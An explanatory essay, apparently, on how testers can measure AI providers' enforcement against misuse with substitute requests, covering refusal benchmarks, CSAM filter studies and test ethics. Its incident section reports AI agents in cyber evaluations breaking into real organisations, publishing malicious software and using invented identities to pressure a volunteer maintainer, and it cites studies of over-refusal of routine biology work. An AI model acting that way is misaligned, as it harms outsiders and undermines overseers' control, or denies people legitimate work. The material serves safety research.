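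The same documentation can help testers work out what blocked a request. When a classifier stops Claude, the developer's software receives a label that marks the refusal and usually names the policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. A tester who connects through software can therefore distinguish the two kinds of refusal, but can't tell from either whether a person will later review the account.

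Stopping the answer does nothing about a request that is itself dangerous or illegal.

### Matching the substitute to the layer

A tester can combine these methods. For example, some of the 40 accounts might state a harmful intention and ask about a well-known hazard, while the comparison accounts ask benign questions. Both groups would have the same tight limit on the length of replies. The table shows what each substitute can test when used alone, assuming it comes from a believable account.

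| Substitute | Model refusal | Classifiers | Account review | Bans | Reports to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed marker | No | Only whether they react to the marker | Whether a flag reaches staff, but not how well they judge it | Whether a ban takes effect and covers linked accounts | Only if the authorities take part |
| Benign task | False alarms | False alarms | False alarms | False alarms | False alarms, if any occur |
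| Incomplete or inert payload | Partly, since the model may correct the payload | Partly, since they may rightly ignore it | Yes, unless staff recognise the dummy | Yes, unless staff recognise the dummy | Possibly, if the intention seems credible |
| Public or obsolete hazard | Yes, for familiar hazards | Yes, for familiar hazards | Yes, if the user states a harmful intention | Yes, if the user states a harmful intention | Yes, if the threat seems imminent and credible |
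| Consenting person as target | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the target appears to be the user | Yes, unless the target appears to be the user | Possibly, for example after threats |
| Real request stopped before delivery | Yes | Yes for requests, but for answers only if the model writes enough | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the threat seems imminent and credible |

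## How much does a substitute weaken the result?

When a provider bans an account that sent substitute payloads, the tester learns how the provider treats the substitute. To conclude anything about real misuse, the tester must assume that the provider would treat a real request much the same way. Enforcement will seem weaker than it is if the substitute looks too innocent, and stronger if the substitute is full of alarming words.

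### Too innocent or too alarming

A substitute, such as *E. coli* in place of the plague bacterium, can make a request look too innocent. A tester who worries about this may overcorrect by filling the request with talk of weapons and killing. A filter that looks for such words will catch the tester but miss skilled misusers, who rarely write so openly.

Each kind of error in a substitute undermines some conclusions but not others. For example, if a provider bans 35 of 40 accounts whose requests looked milder than real misuse, it would probably ban real misusers at least as often, so the tester can treat that rate as a minimum. If the provider banned only two of the 40, the tester could conclude little, because the requests may not have deserved a ban.

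If the test requests are more alarming than real ones, a low ban rate is more informative than a high one. A provider that bans only two of 40 users who announce a plan to poison someone will probably also miss poisoners who don't reveal their plans. If it bans 35, it might only be good at catching users who are this open.

Even a high minimum may not mean good enforcement, since a provider that closed every account that mentioned microbes would reach it too.

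Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, describe a similar problem in studies that give volunteers a stand-in laboratory task to test whether AI helps amateurs make biological weapons. Such a study may overestimate the danger if the task is too simple, or if the volunteers get equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain. It may underestimate the danger if the volunteers have less time and determination than an attacker. According to Ho and Berg, a model that does badly on multiple-choice biology tests probably adds little risk, but a good score is ambiguous because the tests leave out so much of the real work.

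This reasoning works only if the tester knows whether the substitute raises or lowers the ban rate, and one substitute can push it in both directions. For example, violent language about an invented organism may draw more flags than a real request but also lead reviewers to clear the account. The tester sees only the combined effect, so the measured ban rate can't be treated as a minimum or a maximum for real misuse.

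### Six bans out of forty

A worked example shows how large the error can be. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose the tester's 40 accounts all send substitute payloads and the provider bans six of them, or 15%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty for a proportion from a small sample, runs from about 7% to 29%. It accounts for chance, since another 40 accounts sending the same kind of request might have produced four bans or nine, but not for any difference between the substitutes and real misuse.

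We can estimate that difference by assuming that every ban requires a flag from a classifier and then a decision by a reviewer. The ban rate is then the share of accounts that classifiers flag, multiplied by the share of flagged accounts that reviewers ban.

Suppose the classifiers flag 30% of the substitute accounts but would flag 90% of accounts that sent matched real requests. Matched requests come from the same kind of persona, with the same history and topic, and differ only in the payload. The classifiers flagged 12 of the tester's 40 accounts, and the reviewers banned half of those. The classifiers would flag 36 of 40 real misusers. If the reviewers banned half of them as well, 18 of the 40, or 45%, would lose their accounts.

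But the reviewers may have cleared the other six test accounts because they could see that the requests were harmless. They would have no such reason to clear a real misuser. In that case they would ban all 36, and the rate for real misuse would be 90%.

The same six bans are also compatible with very weak enforcement. If the substitutes were full of alarming words, the classifiers might have flagged 36 of them and the reviewers banned only six. Forty real misusers who chose their words carefully might trigger 12 flags. If the reviewers again banned one flagged account in six, two of the 40 misusers (5%) would lose their accounts.

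| Assumption | 40 substitute accounts | 40 real misusers | Ban rate for real misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider treats both alike | 12 flagged, 6 banned | 12 flagged, 6 banned | 15% |
| Substitutes look milder to classifiers | 12 flagged, 6 banned | 36 flagged, 18 banned | 45% |
| Substitutes look milder to classifiers, and reviewers clear half of those flagged as harmless | 12 flagged, 6 cleared, 6 banned | 36 flagged, 36 banned | 90% |
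| Substitutes look more alarming to classifiers | 36 flagged, 6 banned | 12 flagged, 2 banned | 5% |

In all four cases, the tester sees six accounts close and 34 stay open, but cannot see the flags or the reviewers' reasons. The estimate therefore depends on an assumption the tester cannot check.

Opening more accounts would not solve this. If the tester used 400 accounts and the provider banned 60, the interval would narrow to about 12% to 19%. The tester would know the ban rate for substitutes much more precisely, but the rate for real misuse could still be 5%, 45% or 90%.

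With only 40 accounts, sampling error matters as well as uncertainty about how much using substitutes changes the ban rate. Even if the tester knew that the provider bans real misusers exactly three times as often as substitute accounts, the interval of 7% to 29% for substitutes would become roughly 21% to 87% for real misusers.

Some of the six bans may also be unrelated to the payload. If the provider also banned two of 40 harmless comparison accounts, the payload would account for only about four of the six. With groups this small, the difference between six bans and two could easily be due to chance.

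The tester can safely report that the provider banned six of 40 accounts that sent a particular kind of request. To claim that the provider bans at least 15% of real misusers, the tester must also argue that the substitutes looked no worse than real requests to both the classifiers and the reviewers. Claiming that it misses 85% of misusers requires arguing instead that the substitutes looked at least as bad as real requests.

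### How a provider could check part of the answer

The provider can see the flags, so it could measure how differently its classifiers treat substitutes and real requests. After the test, the tester would give the provider the conversations from the 40 accounts. The provider would pair each with a matched real request and run both through the classifier versions used during the test. It could run them on a private copy of the system, without sending an answer to anyone. The provider would need to share only the two flag rates outside the company.

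Real requests are better drawn from cases that came to light outside the provider's own enforcement, such as through the police or a tip from another company. The provider's records of banned users are convenient because nobody would have to write new harmful requests, but they cover only the misusers it caught, often because a classifier flagged them. The same classifiers will do well on those requests again, which would exaggerate the flag rate for real misuse. An independent specialist could also write the matching requests, under the same precautions that providers use for their own dangerous tests.

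The provider would need more than a handful of pairs. If it ran 100 pairs and the classifiers flagged 30 substitutes and 90 real requests, it would estimate that real requests are three times as likely to be flagged. The 95% interval for that ratio would run from about 2.2 to 4.1 if the two groups were treated as separate samples. The tester could then rule out that the classifiers treat both alike, though only for requests similar to those in the replay.

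This kind of replay tests the classifiers but not the reviewers. The provider could look up why its staff cleared some of the test accounts, and might find that they recognised six of the 12 as harmless. It is harder to establish whether staff would have banned the matching real users. The provider could add the real requests to the ordinary review queue without telling the staff, but this would expose them to dangerous material and take time away from live cases. A replay of the text alone would also leave out the location, payment details and linked accounts that may influence a ban.

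An outsider would have to trust the provider's figures unless an auditor could inspect the pairs. The provider has an incentive to choose blatant real requests, since a high flag rate for them would make a poor test result look like the fault of the substitutes. The tester and provider could reduce this problem by agreeing on the matching rules before either knows how many accounts were banned.

Some public benchmarks already use matched requests to test models. Marshall and colleagues describe FORTRESS, which pairs harmful prompts on subjects such as weapons and political violence with benign counterparts and scores how models respond to both. Outsiders can't observe the flags that lead to account review, but a provider could use the same design to test them.

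### Does alarming wording decide what gets blocked?

The calculation assumed large differences in how classifiers treat substitutes and real requests. The closest public evidence on whether they exist comes from studies of refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) compared routine biology with disguised hazards. Several of the researchers work at LatchBio, a biology software company.

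Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks for AI agents, which can open files and use software to complete work in several steps. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research. These often contained words that might trigger a filter, such as "pathogen". One was a request for molecules that would bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The other 46 were "red-team" tasks, fictional requests with a hidden hazard. In one, the user asks in ordinary laboratory language how to produce a protein, and only the attached data file shows that the protein is toxic.

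The researchers ran every task three times on each of 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software through which the model works. Refusal rates across the combinations ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks, which contained disguised hazards. Nearly all the combinations refused the routine tasks more often.

Combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* interprets this as evidence of "a single underlying trigger: surface text", meaning that the systems react to words in the request and largely ignore the biology.

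The correlation doesn't show this, because it could be just as high if the models ignored wording and judged only the biology, as long as some were cautious and others lax. The cautious models would refuse more tasks of both kinds, and the lax ones fewer. A similar pattern appears outside biology. In OR-Bench, a study of 32 models that Marshall and colleagues cite, the models that blocked more toxic prompts also wrongly rejected more benign ones. The 16 points in LatchBio's correlation are also less independent than they seem, because they come from ten models made by four companies, and six of the models appear twice with different harnesses.

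Better evidence for LatchBio's reading is that the systems refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones. A system responding to the hazards should have done the opposite. Also, most refusals came from the providers' filters before the model had reasoned about the task. Wintermute and colleagues found that OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model refused only 4%. A filter that acts before the model opens an attached file can't respond to the file's contents.

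Even so, the two sets of tasks differ in subject as well as wording, and the hazard is in the text of one set and the files of the other. A filter that flagged any work on cobra toxin, however the user described it, would produce the same pattern as one that flagged the word "toxin". To tell these filters apart, researchers need to give a system the same task in different words.

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports such a comparison. Ten models refused most of a set of harmful requests containing overtly alarming language but answered most of them once that language was removed. The rewriting also changed some of the context, so vocabulary may not explain the whole difference. But the study gives testers good reason to doubt that a provider that catches blatant requests will also catch careful ones.

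Other results show that wording isn't the only thing that triggers refusals. *ABC-Bench* hid the malicious purpose of one of its tasks, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. In a later test by LatchBio, xAI's Grok 4.6 refused more than half of the red-team tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones. Nearly all its refusals came from the model itself, which recognised some hazards in mislabelled files and behind innocent cover stories.

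SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* also found that overcautious models tended to refuse harmless questions close to dangerous knowledge, rather than refusing biology questions indiscriminately. This pattern suggests poor judgement of borderline questions more than it suggests a simple list of forbidden words.

These studies suggest that wording strongly affects some filters, but that models can also respond to the underlying task. A substitute may therefore distort the results for one provider more than for another. Suppose provider A relies on a filter that reacts to words, while provider B lets its model examine the task. An alarming but harmless payload might lead A to flag 30 of 40 accounts and B only ten. B could easily do better than A against real misusers who write carefully. Sending both providers the same substitute would then favour A, even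 though the comparison would look fair.

Comparisons over time have the same weakness. SecureBio saw large changes in model behaviour during the three months in which it finished its benchmark and paper. If a provider's ban rate for a substitute falls from 30% to 15%, enforcement may have weakened, or the provider may have become better at recognising harmless requests.

All these studies measured refusals, so they give only a hint of how far a substitute distorts ban rates.

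### A child wearing glasses

Researchers cannot compare a substitute with real CSAM themselves, because producing the real material is illegal. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) therefore had to choose a substitute they could never check. They studied a safeguard inside image generators, so their findings do not apply directly to bans, but they discuss the problem of substitutes unusually openly.

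Child-safety groups have advised developers to keep pictures of children out of training data that also contains adult sexual content. Removing only known abuse images isn't enough, because an image generator can combine concepts it learned separately. Creţu and colleagues wanted to know whether removing pictures of children would stop a generator from producing CSAM.

The researchers used "child wearing glasses" as their stand-in for CSAM. Both require a generator to combine the idea of a child with another idea. The researchers chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. Pictures of children in glasses also raise no ethical concerns of their own.

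The researchers first tested more than 20 automated methods for finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 94% of the children's images in a sample of 10,000 pictures but wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children. A developer who used this method on a collection of billions of pictures would still leave millions of images of children in the training data.

They then trained image generators from scratch on two public collections of 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures. For each collection, they trained one generator on all the pictures and another on those left after filtering. They kept the other training conditions as similar as possible so that any difference between the two would come from the filter.

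The generators produced 2,400 images for the main experiments. Creţu and colleagues recruited 1,135 people online to judge whether the images showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child seemed. Each person saw 12 images from a single experiment, to avoid comparisons between generators, and at least three people rated every image. The researchers counted a rating as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that the image showed a child wearing glasses.

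Filtering made such images only slightly harder to produce. A user needed at most 12 prompts to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, so 12 attempts correspond to a success rate of roughly 22% per image. With the larger collection, nine attempts were enough.

The filter also made the children in the generated images look older, raising their average apparent age from about seven and a half to about 15. After the researchers adjusted for differences in style and quality, the gap was still at least six years. A count of successes alone would have missed this change, because an image of a child in glasses counts as a success whether the child looks seven or 15.

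Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps its model private and none when anyone can download and modify it. They acknowledge that they cannot confirm whether pictures of children in glasses are a good stand-in for CSAM. CSAM is more complex, and a generator's ability to produce the two may differ. All their images contained faces and any visible bodies were clothed, whereas abuse images may not show a face.

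If CSAM is harder to generate than an image of a child in glasses, the figure of 12 prompts is too low and the filter works better than the study suggests. Comparing filtered and unfiltered generators reduces this problem a little, because the estimate of how much filtering helps would still be roughly right if the substitute made the task easier for both to the same degree. The researchers have no way to check whether it did.

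The filtered generators could still draw children, so the filter failed to remove the ability it was meant to remove. This finding depends much less on the stand-in than the claim that the generators could also produce CSAM within a dozen attempts, which requires the further assumption about glasses.

Creţu and colleagues also note that a defence is clearly inadequate if a user needs only a few attempts to get past it. Needing many attempts wouldn't prove that it is adequate, though, because offenders may have plenty of time and computing power, and can share the burden.

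Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, used a simpler stand-in at the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted to detect small add-on files that teach an image generator to produce CSAM without running them, which could create illegal images. They trained harmless add-ons on faces of children, youths and adults, and tested whether a detector could distinguish the groups using only the files. It scored 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

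Age is only one part of what makes an image CSAM, and the researchers trained no harmful add-ons. Their result is strong evidence that an add-on can reveal the age of the people it was trained on. But a detector that recognises only age might also flag an add-on made from family photographs. A website therefore can't use the score to estimate how many abusive add-ons the detector would catch or how many innocent ones it would flag.

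## What harm can a realistic test do, and when is it justified?

Testers could avoid the errors that substitutes introduce by using the real thing. Slovak police did this in January 2010, when they hid real explosive in airline luggage to train sniffer dogs, and some of it ended up in a flat in Dublin.

### The explosive that flew to Dublin

During the exercise at Poprad airport on 2 January, an officer hid two pieces of RDX, a high explosive, among the luggage for a flight to Ireland (Terenzani, 2010, *Slovak police mistakenly plant explosive on Poprad-to-Dublin flight*). The dogs found both pieces, but the officer left one, weighing 95 grams, attached to a backpack. The Slovak interior ministry said he had gone to another job and forgotten it, according to *Slovakian comedy of errors* in The Irish Times.

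The backpack belonged to a 49-year-old electrician living in Dublin. The pilot learned about the explosive before take-off and decided to fly anyway. Poprad airport sent a warning to Dublin, but it went to a baggage-handling company, which said nothing in the message indicated an emergency. On Monday evening Slovak officials called the electrician, who looked in his bag and found the explosive. They told him that the Irish authorities knew about it and would contact him.

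Dublin airport says it heard nothing until Tuesday morning. Irish police then raided the man's flat and arrested him, and people had to leave neighbouring homes and businesses. The police released him without charge that afternoon. Slovak officials said they had explained that he was innocent, but the Irish police said they couldn't be sure the call had come from a genuine official. An AI tester who tells officers "this was only a test" may face the same doubt.

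Early reports made the exercise look like a failure of screening. Newsday, for example, reported that the police had hidden bomb components in nine bags and that airport security had missed one. The ministry later said that only one passenger's bag was involved. If the ministry's version is right, the dogs worked as intended and the clean-up caused all the harm.

The Irish Times' *Security test exposed people to great danger* argued that the exercise had risked many lives, but the head of the Slovak border police said the RDX could not have exploded without other components. Even if he was right, the exercise led to the arrest of an innocent man.

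The ministry wanted to keep the dogs alert "in a real environment", according to HeraldNet's *Slovak security test ends with explosives on plane*. It could have done this without involving a passenger, by having the dogs search for the same explosive, at the same airport, in a bag belonging to an officer who wasn't flying. A month later the interior minister banned the use of real explosive in travellers' luggage and said there were other ways to do the same training, according to Vilikovská (2010), in *Slovak Interior Minister says real explosives no longer used for trainings*. His police had already used dummies in some exercises.

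Czech Airlines had stricter rules. Its security chief said that the airline tested only with specially marked products and that everyone taking part in an exercise had to know exactly what it involved (Valček 2010, *Czech airlines' security chief says ČSA always uses mocked-up materials*). These rules would have protected the electrician, but a tester who needs to surprise the staff cannot follow them fully.

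### AI agents that reached real targets

In 2026 two organisations lost control of realistic tests of AI agents. The incidents show how such tests can affect outsiders. They are not evidence of whether providers ban misusers, because the tests measured how well the agents could perform cyberattacks.

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The tests were games in which the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied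 the test environment.

In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before it was removed about an hour later. In the sixth, an experimental model attacked a third organisation but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

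The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer who maintained it. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

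These incidents suggest that a test needs a physical or technical barrier, since describing the boundary may not be enough. Anthropic's instruction made matters worse because Claude, told that it had no internet access, treated most of the real systems it met as part of the game. AISI had neither told its agents to leave real people alone nor built a barrier that would have stopped them.

A barrier also has to hold every time, because even a low failure rate can cause harm over many runs. Only about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed reached a real organisation's systems, but there were still three victims. The first incidents dated from April, and nobody noticed them until July. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions. AISI's agents were active for up to three days before its general security monitoring raised an alarm.

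A tester with 40 chatbot accounts runs less risk of this kind, because the public versions of the models have safeguards that the evaluators had switched off. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. The tester can also turn off features that let the chatbot browse websites or run code. But an enforcement test can still affect outsiders, because the provider may report the account to the police, and no setting on the tester's computer can prevent that.

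### The cost of a false alarm

Besides taking up reviewers' time, a false alarm can reach people outside the provider who have even less chance of recognising a test.

The CyberTipline, the US child-exploitation hotline run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 of these, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. More than 10% of the reports from companies lacked the information needed to work out where the offence took place.

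AI has added to the load of reports. NCMEC counted 4,700 connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI services and concerned suspected abuse material in training data. None of these contained information that investigators could act on.

Forty false reports would barely change such totals. But testers try to make their reports convincing, and convincing reports are more likely to be escalated as urgent. NCMEC escalates about 145 reports on an average day, so 40 false ones escalated on the same day would increase its urgent work by more than a quarter.

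The police can't easily set such reports aside. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, based on interviews with 66 people, describes officers who are overwhelmed by reports and struggle to rank them. Two reports might each concern someone who uploaded a single illegal image, and nothing in either would show that one could lead nowhere and the other to a child who is still being abused. A test would add another report that leads nowhere, and officers might spend days looking for a suspect or victim who doesn't exist.

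A realistic test might also lead police to the tester. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* describes a woman who, according to an arrest report, told Claude in September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. Anthropic's reviewers alerted the police, who arrested her, and she now faces a felony charge. She described the conversation as a diary. The Florida law covers written threats sent in any way that allows another person to see them, which may include a chat that a provider's staff can read. A tester who typed the same words in character might be arrested before they could explain the test.

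Not every report ends this way. In August, Anthropic reported a user to police for threatening its chief executive in a chat, and they did not arrest or charge him. The tester cannot know in advance how police will respond.

An innocent person can also suffer lasting losses. A father in California shared photographs of his toddler's genitals so a doctor could examine an illness, and Google's systems flagged them as abuse. Police investigated him for nearly ten months and concluded that no crime had occurred, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. Google had disabled his account, and he lost access to his emails, his phone plan and pictures of his son's first years. The digital-rights group EFF describes a second father whom Google wrongly reported, and blames the company's human reviewers as well as its algorithms. Neither man was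 running a test, but a tester who uses a personal account could lose as much.

Testers can reduce this risk by leaving a dated plan with a lawyer or an ethics committee before they open any accounts. The Dublin case suggests that the plan should name someone whose identity the police can check for themselves, though the officers will still have lost time on the test.

### Necessity, proportionality and consent

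Research ethics and the oversight of covert policing provide three conditions for judging whether a test's harm is justified: the test should be necessary, its harm should be proportionate to its benefit, and it should not endanger people who have not agreed to take part.

A harmful test is necessary only if no safer test could answer the question. The Slovak exercise failed this condition, as the minister effectively admitted when he said there were other ways to train the dogs. AISI's case is less clear. It gave its agents internet access partly to let them download tools, and access to a short list of websites might have been enough for that. But it also wanted to measure what the agents could do under the conditions of a capable attacker, including access to the open internet. AISI now says that internet access must be "actively justified" for each evaluation rather than granted by default.

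Whether a test's harm is proportionate depends on how the result will be used. A test may prevent serious harm if a regulator will require changes when a provider performs badly, but even a small burden on reviewers is hard to defend if nobody will act on the result. The balance of harm and benefit can also change between tests. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it did not reconsider quickly enough as the models became more capable.

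Consent is the hardest condition to meet. The Irish electrician, the software maintainer and the owners of the 15 systems never agreed to take part. A literal consent requirement would also forbid every surprise test of enforcement, because the reviewers have not agreed to read invented threats.

A more workable rule would let a provider's managers consent to an occasional test on behalf of their staff, who already read alarming messages as part of their job. But those managers can't consent for the police, or for someone in danger whose case is delayed by a false one. A tester who has no agreement with the provider lacks even the managers' consent, and should use few accounts, spread them over time and avoid any claim that an attack is about to happen.

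### A ladder for the forty accounts

The tester can apply these conditions by starting with the least harmful test that could answer the question. Suppose a regulator will demand changes unless the provider bans at least half of the users who seek help with a biological weapon. The tester has prepared 40 accounts but may not need all of them.

| Step | What the tester does | What the result can settle | Who could still be harmed |
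|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspects the provider's records of past cases | Whether staff act on the flags they receive | Users whose conversations the tester reads |
| 2 | Sends an agreed marker from a few accounts | Whether a flag leads to a review and a ban | Almost nobody |
| 3 | Uses ten accounts to send requests that look milder than real misuse | Whether enforcement is strong enough, if the provider bans most of them | Reviewers and people with real cases, through short delays |
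| 4 | Uses the other 30 accounts to send closer substitutes, while one manager stands ready to stop police reports | A better estimate of the ban rate | The same people, through longer delays |
| 5 | Sends real requests, but the provider withholds the answers | The ban rate for those requests | The same people, and staff who handle the answers |
| 6 | Sends real requests and receives the answers | The same, without relying on the provider to set up the test | Anyone whom the answers could help an attacker to hurt |

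The tester should move to a more realistic test only if the result so far leaves the regulator's decision open and the next test could settle it. A bad result from one of the less realistic tests may be enough. If the provider's records show that staff routinely ignore flags about biological weapons, the regulator can demand changes without anyone opening an account. The same is true if a marker that should lead to a ban doesn't.

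A good result can also end the test early. Suppose the provider bans nine of the ten accounts in step 3. The 95% interval for its ban rate is then about 60% to 98%, entirely above the regulator's 50% threshold. Those requests looked milder than real ones, so the provider would probably ban real misusers at least as often, and the test can stop without using the other 30 accounts.

If the provider bans only one of the ten, the interval runs from about 2% to 40%, so the provider bans fewer than half of the accounts that send mild requests. But it might treat real misuse more severely. The decision therefore remains open, and the tester has a reason to try closer substitutes.

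The tester should write down these stopping rules in advance, because someone who checks the results at every step and stops as soon as they look convincing will be misled by chance more often than the 95% figure implies. Like the earlier intervals, these assume that the accounts are independent.

Without the provider's help, the tester cannot carry out steps 1, 2 and 5, and has no manager who could stop a police report in step 4. That leaves very few options between mild substitutes and real requests with real answers. A provider that refuses to cooperate therefore makes it easier for outsiders to argue that a dangerous test is necessary, though the test is no less dangerous.

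### The case for real requests, and the case against

Misusers ignore these limits, sending real requests and keeping the answers. As the example of six bans showed, a test with substitutes might not reveal how many misusers a provider misses. The possible harms are also unequal, since a test inconveniences some reviewers and produces some dangerous text, while an undetected attacker with a biological weapon could kill many people.

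Supporters of real requests can also argue that the danger exists before the test begins. If the model gives a tester instructions for a weapon, it would presumably give them to other users too. A careful tester's copy adds little to that danger, and the test may lead the provider to remove it.

The strongest objection to a realistic test is that exposing weak defences means obtaining dangerous material, and the weaker the provider's defences are, the more of it the tester collects. If the model answered all 40 accounts and the provider banned none, the result would be striking, but the tester would also have 40 sets of dangerous instructions to keep safe or destroy.

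The tester's copy may also be more useful to an attacker than the chatbot is. Someone who asks a chatbot for instructions doesn't know whether they are correct. To prove that the provider had failed, the tester would probably ask experts to check the answers, and the copy would then show which ones work. The people whom a leak would endanger have no say in whether the tester takes this risk.

Step 5 is attractive because the tester sends a real request, which is the main reason for making a test realistic, but never receives the answer, which is the main source of concern. Step 6 adds little unless the provider refuses to take part or the tester suspects the provider of treating the test accounts differently.

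Even then, the tester shouldn't decide whether step 6 is necessary, because a tester has an interest in a striking result. An independent committee could decide instead, and it should almost always refuse permission for tests involving biological weapons. If there is evidence that the provider fails to ban users who send milder requests, and the provider refuses to cooperate, a regulator would usually have enough reason to demand access to its records.

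A believable threat can be reported to the police and bring officers to someone's door, even if the chatbot's answer is withheld. A test of the whole process, from the user's message to the police report, therefore needs the agreement of the police as well as the provider.

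## How should hazardous outputs be handled?

A tester can try hard to avoid dangerous answers and still receive one. If each of the 40 accounts sent one restricted question to a model that answers one in 20 such questions, the chance of getting at least one answer would be about 87%. The tester therefore needs to decide in advance how to handle any such answer, from the moment it arrives until someone deletes it or describes it in public.

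### Before the first request

The tester should get written approval from someone outside the team who gains nothing from a striking result. The approval should state what kinds of hazardous outputs the team might receive, where it will store them and when it will delete them. It should also name the people who may open them, because a phrase like "authorised staff" lets anyone assume they are included. One of those people should be able to halt the test without asking whoever runs it.

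*How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, advises companies to set up procedures and reporting routes before they begin testing. A test can unintentionally produce illegal material. A tester without a plan might forward the image to a colleague for advice, which may itself be a crime.

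According to the guidance, companies must report such material to NCMEC or the relevant authority even when it comes from their own testing. The group has written a standard template that companies can use to tell NCMEC that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. This should spare investigators some of the false alarms that realistic tests cause. Outside testers aren't reporting on their own product, so they should ask a lawyer and the hotline beforehand which reporting route to use.

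The plan also needs a rule for when to stop, and the simplest is to send no more requests after the first hazardous answer. If the tester uses the accounts one at a time and the model answers one question in 20, the test will stop after about 17 of the 40 accounts on average. If the provider closed none of those 17, its true ban rate could still be as high as about 16%, compared with 7% if it closed none of 40. The tester can still leave the 17 accounts open and watch them, since a ban may come weeks after the request. A tester who needs all 40 should ask the provider to withhold the answers.

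### When an answer arrives

Testers should request no more than the test needs. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), an unnamed scientist describes asking Google's Deep Research for step-by-step instructions for building a virus that caused a past pandemic. The tool produced 8,000 words, but a tester checking only whether it would refuse could have stopped it after a few lines.

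However, even a narrow question can produce a broad answer. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before its release, told the paper that it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". The chatbot gave him, unprompted, a plan for releasing a pathogen on a public transport system. A technical limit on reply length would protect a tester better than careful wording.

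A reply that begins with a refusal can still contain hazardous content. ChatGPT told Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer, that it would not help him model how biological material spreads through the air. It then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city. The tester's software should therefore cut off the reply automatically, so that nobody has to read the rest to check whether it is safe.

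Once a safeguard has failed, the tester should end the conversation. Asking the model to clarify or correct its answer would make the answer more useful to an attacker without revealing anything more about the safeguard.

### Who reads it

Most tests of enforcement don't require anyone to read the replies. The tester wants to know which accounts the provider closes, and a program can check that by trying to log in. Software can also sort replies into refusals and answers, but it should run on the tester's own machine. If the tester used a commercial chatbot to sort them, a second company would receive the dangerous text and might flag the account that sent it.

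Human experts are usually needed to judge how dangerous an answer is. Ackerman and colleagues could not score their biology test automatically because the answers were open-ended. They recruited 15 specialists in microbiology, biosecurity and the covert operations of terrorists and states, and gave each of them roughly 200 to 400 of the 942 answers, so between three and six people read each answer on average. Extra ratings make a score more reliable but mean that more people see the text. A tester with only two or three hazardous answers could ask two vetted experts to rate each one and bring in a third if they disagree.

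Creţu and colleagues chose their raters according to how sensitive the pictures were. People recruited online judged the generated pictures of children wearing glasses. In another experiment, the researchers adapted image generators to reproduce the faces of three real child celebrities. They thought it unethical to show those pictures to outsiders without the children's consent, so five internal raters judged them instead. Because there were so few raters, the researchers ran only their core analyses on these pictures and reported the results separately.

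### Counting illegal images without looking at them

Even one trained viewer may be too many for abuse images. Software can count some of these images without displaying them by using hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of images that their analysts have already judged illegal. A program can calculate the hash of each new file and count those that match the list.

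An exact hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it finds only perfect copies. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, point out the same weakness in lists of AI models built to produce abuse images, where a small change to a model's file is enough to avoid a match. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, records roughly what a picture looks like. Similar pictures get similar hashes, and the software reports a match when two hashes are close enough, so it can still recognise a picture that someone has resized or compressed. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches.

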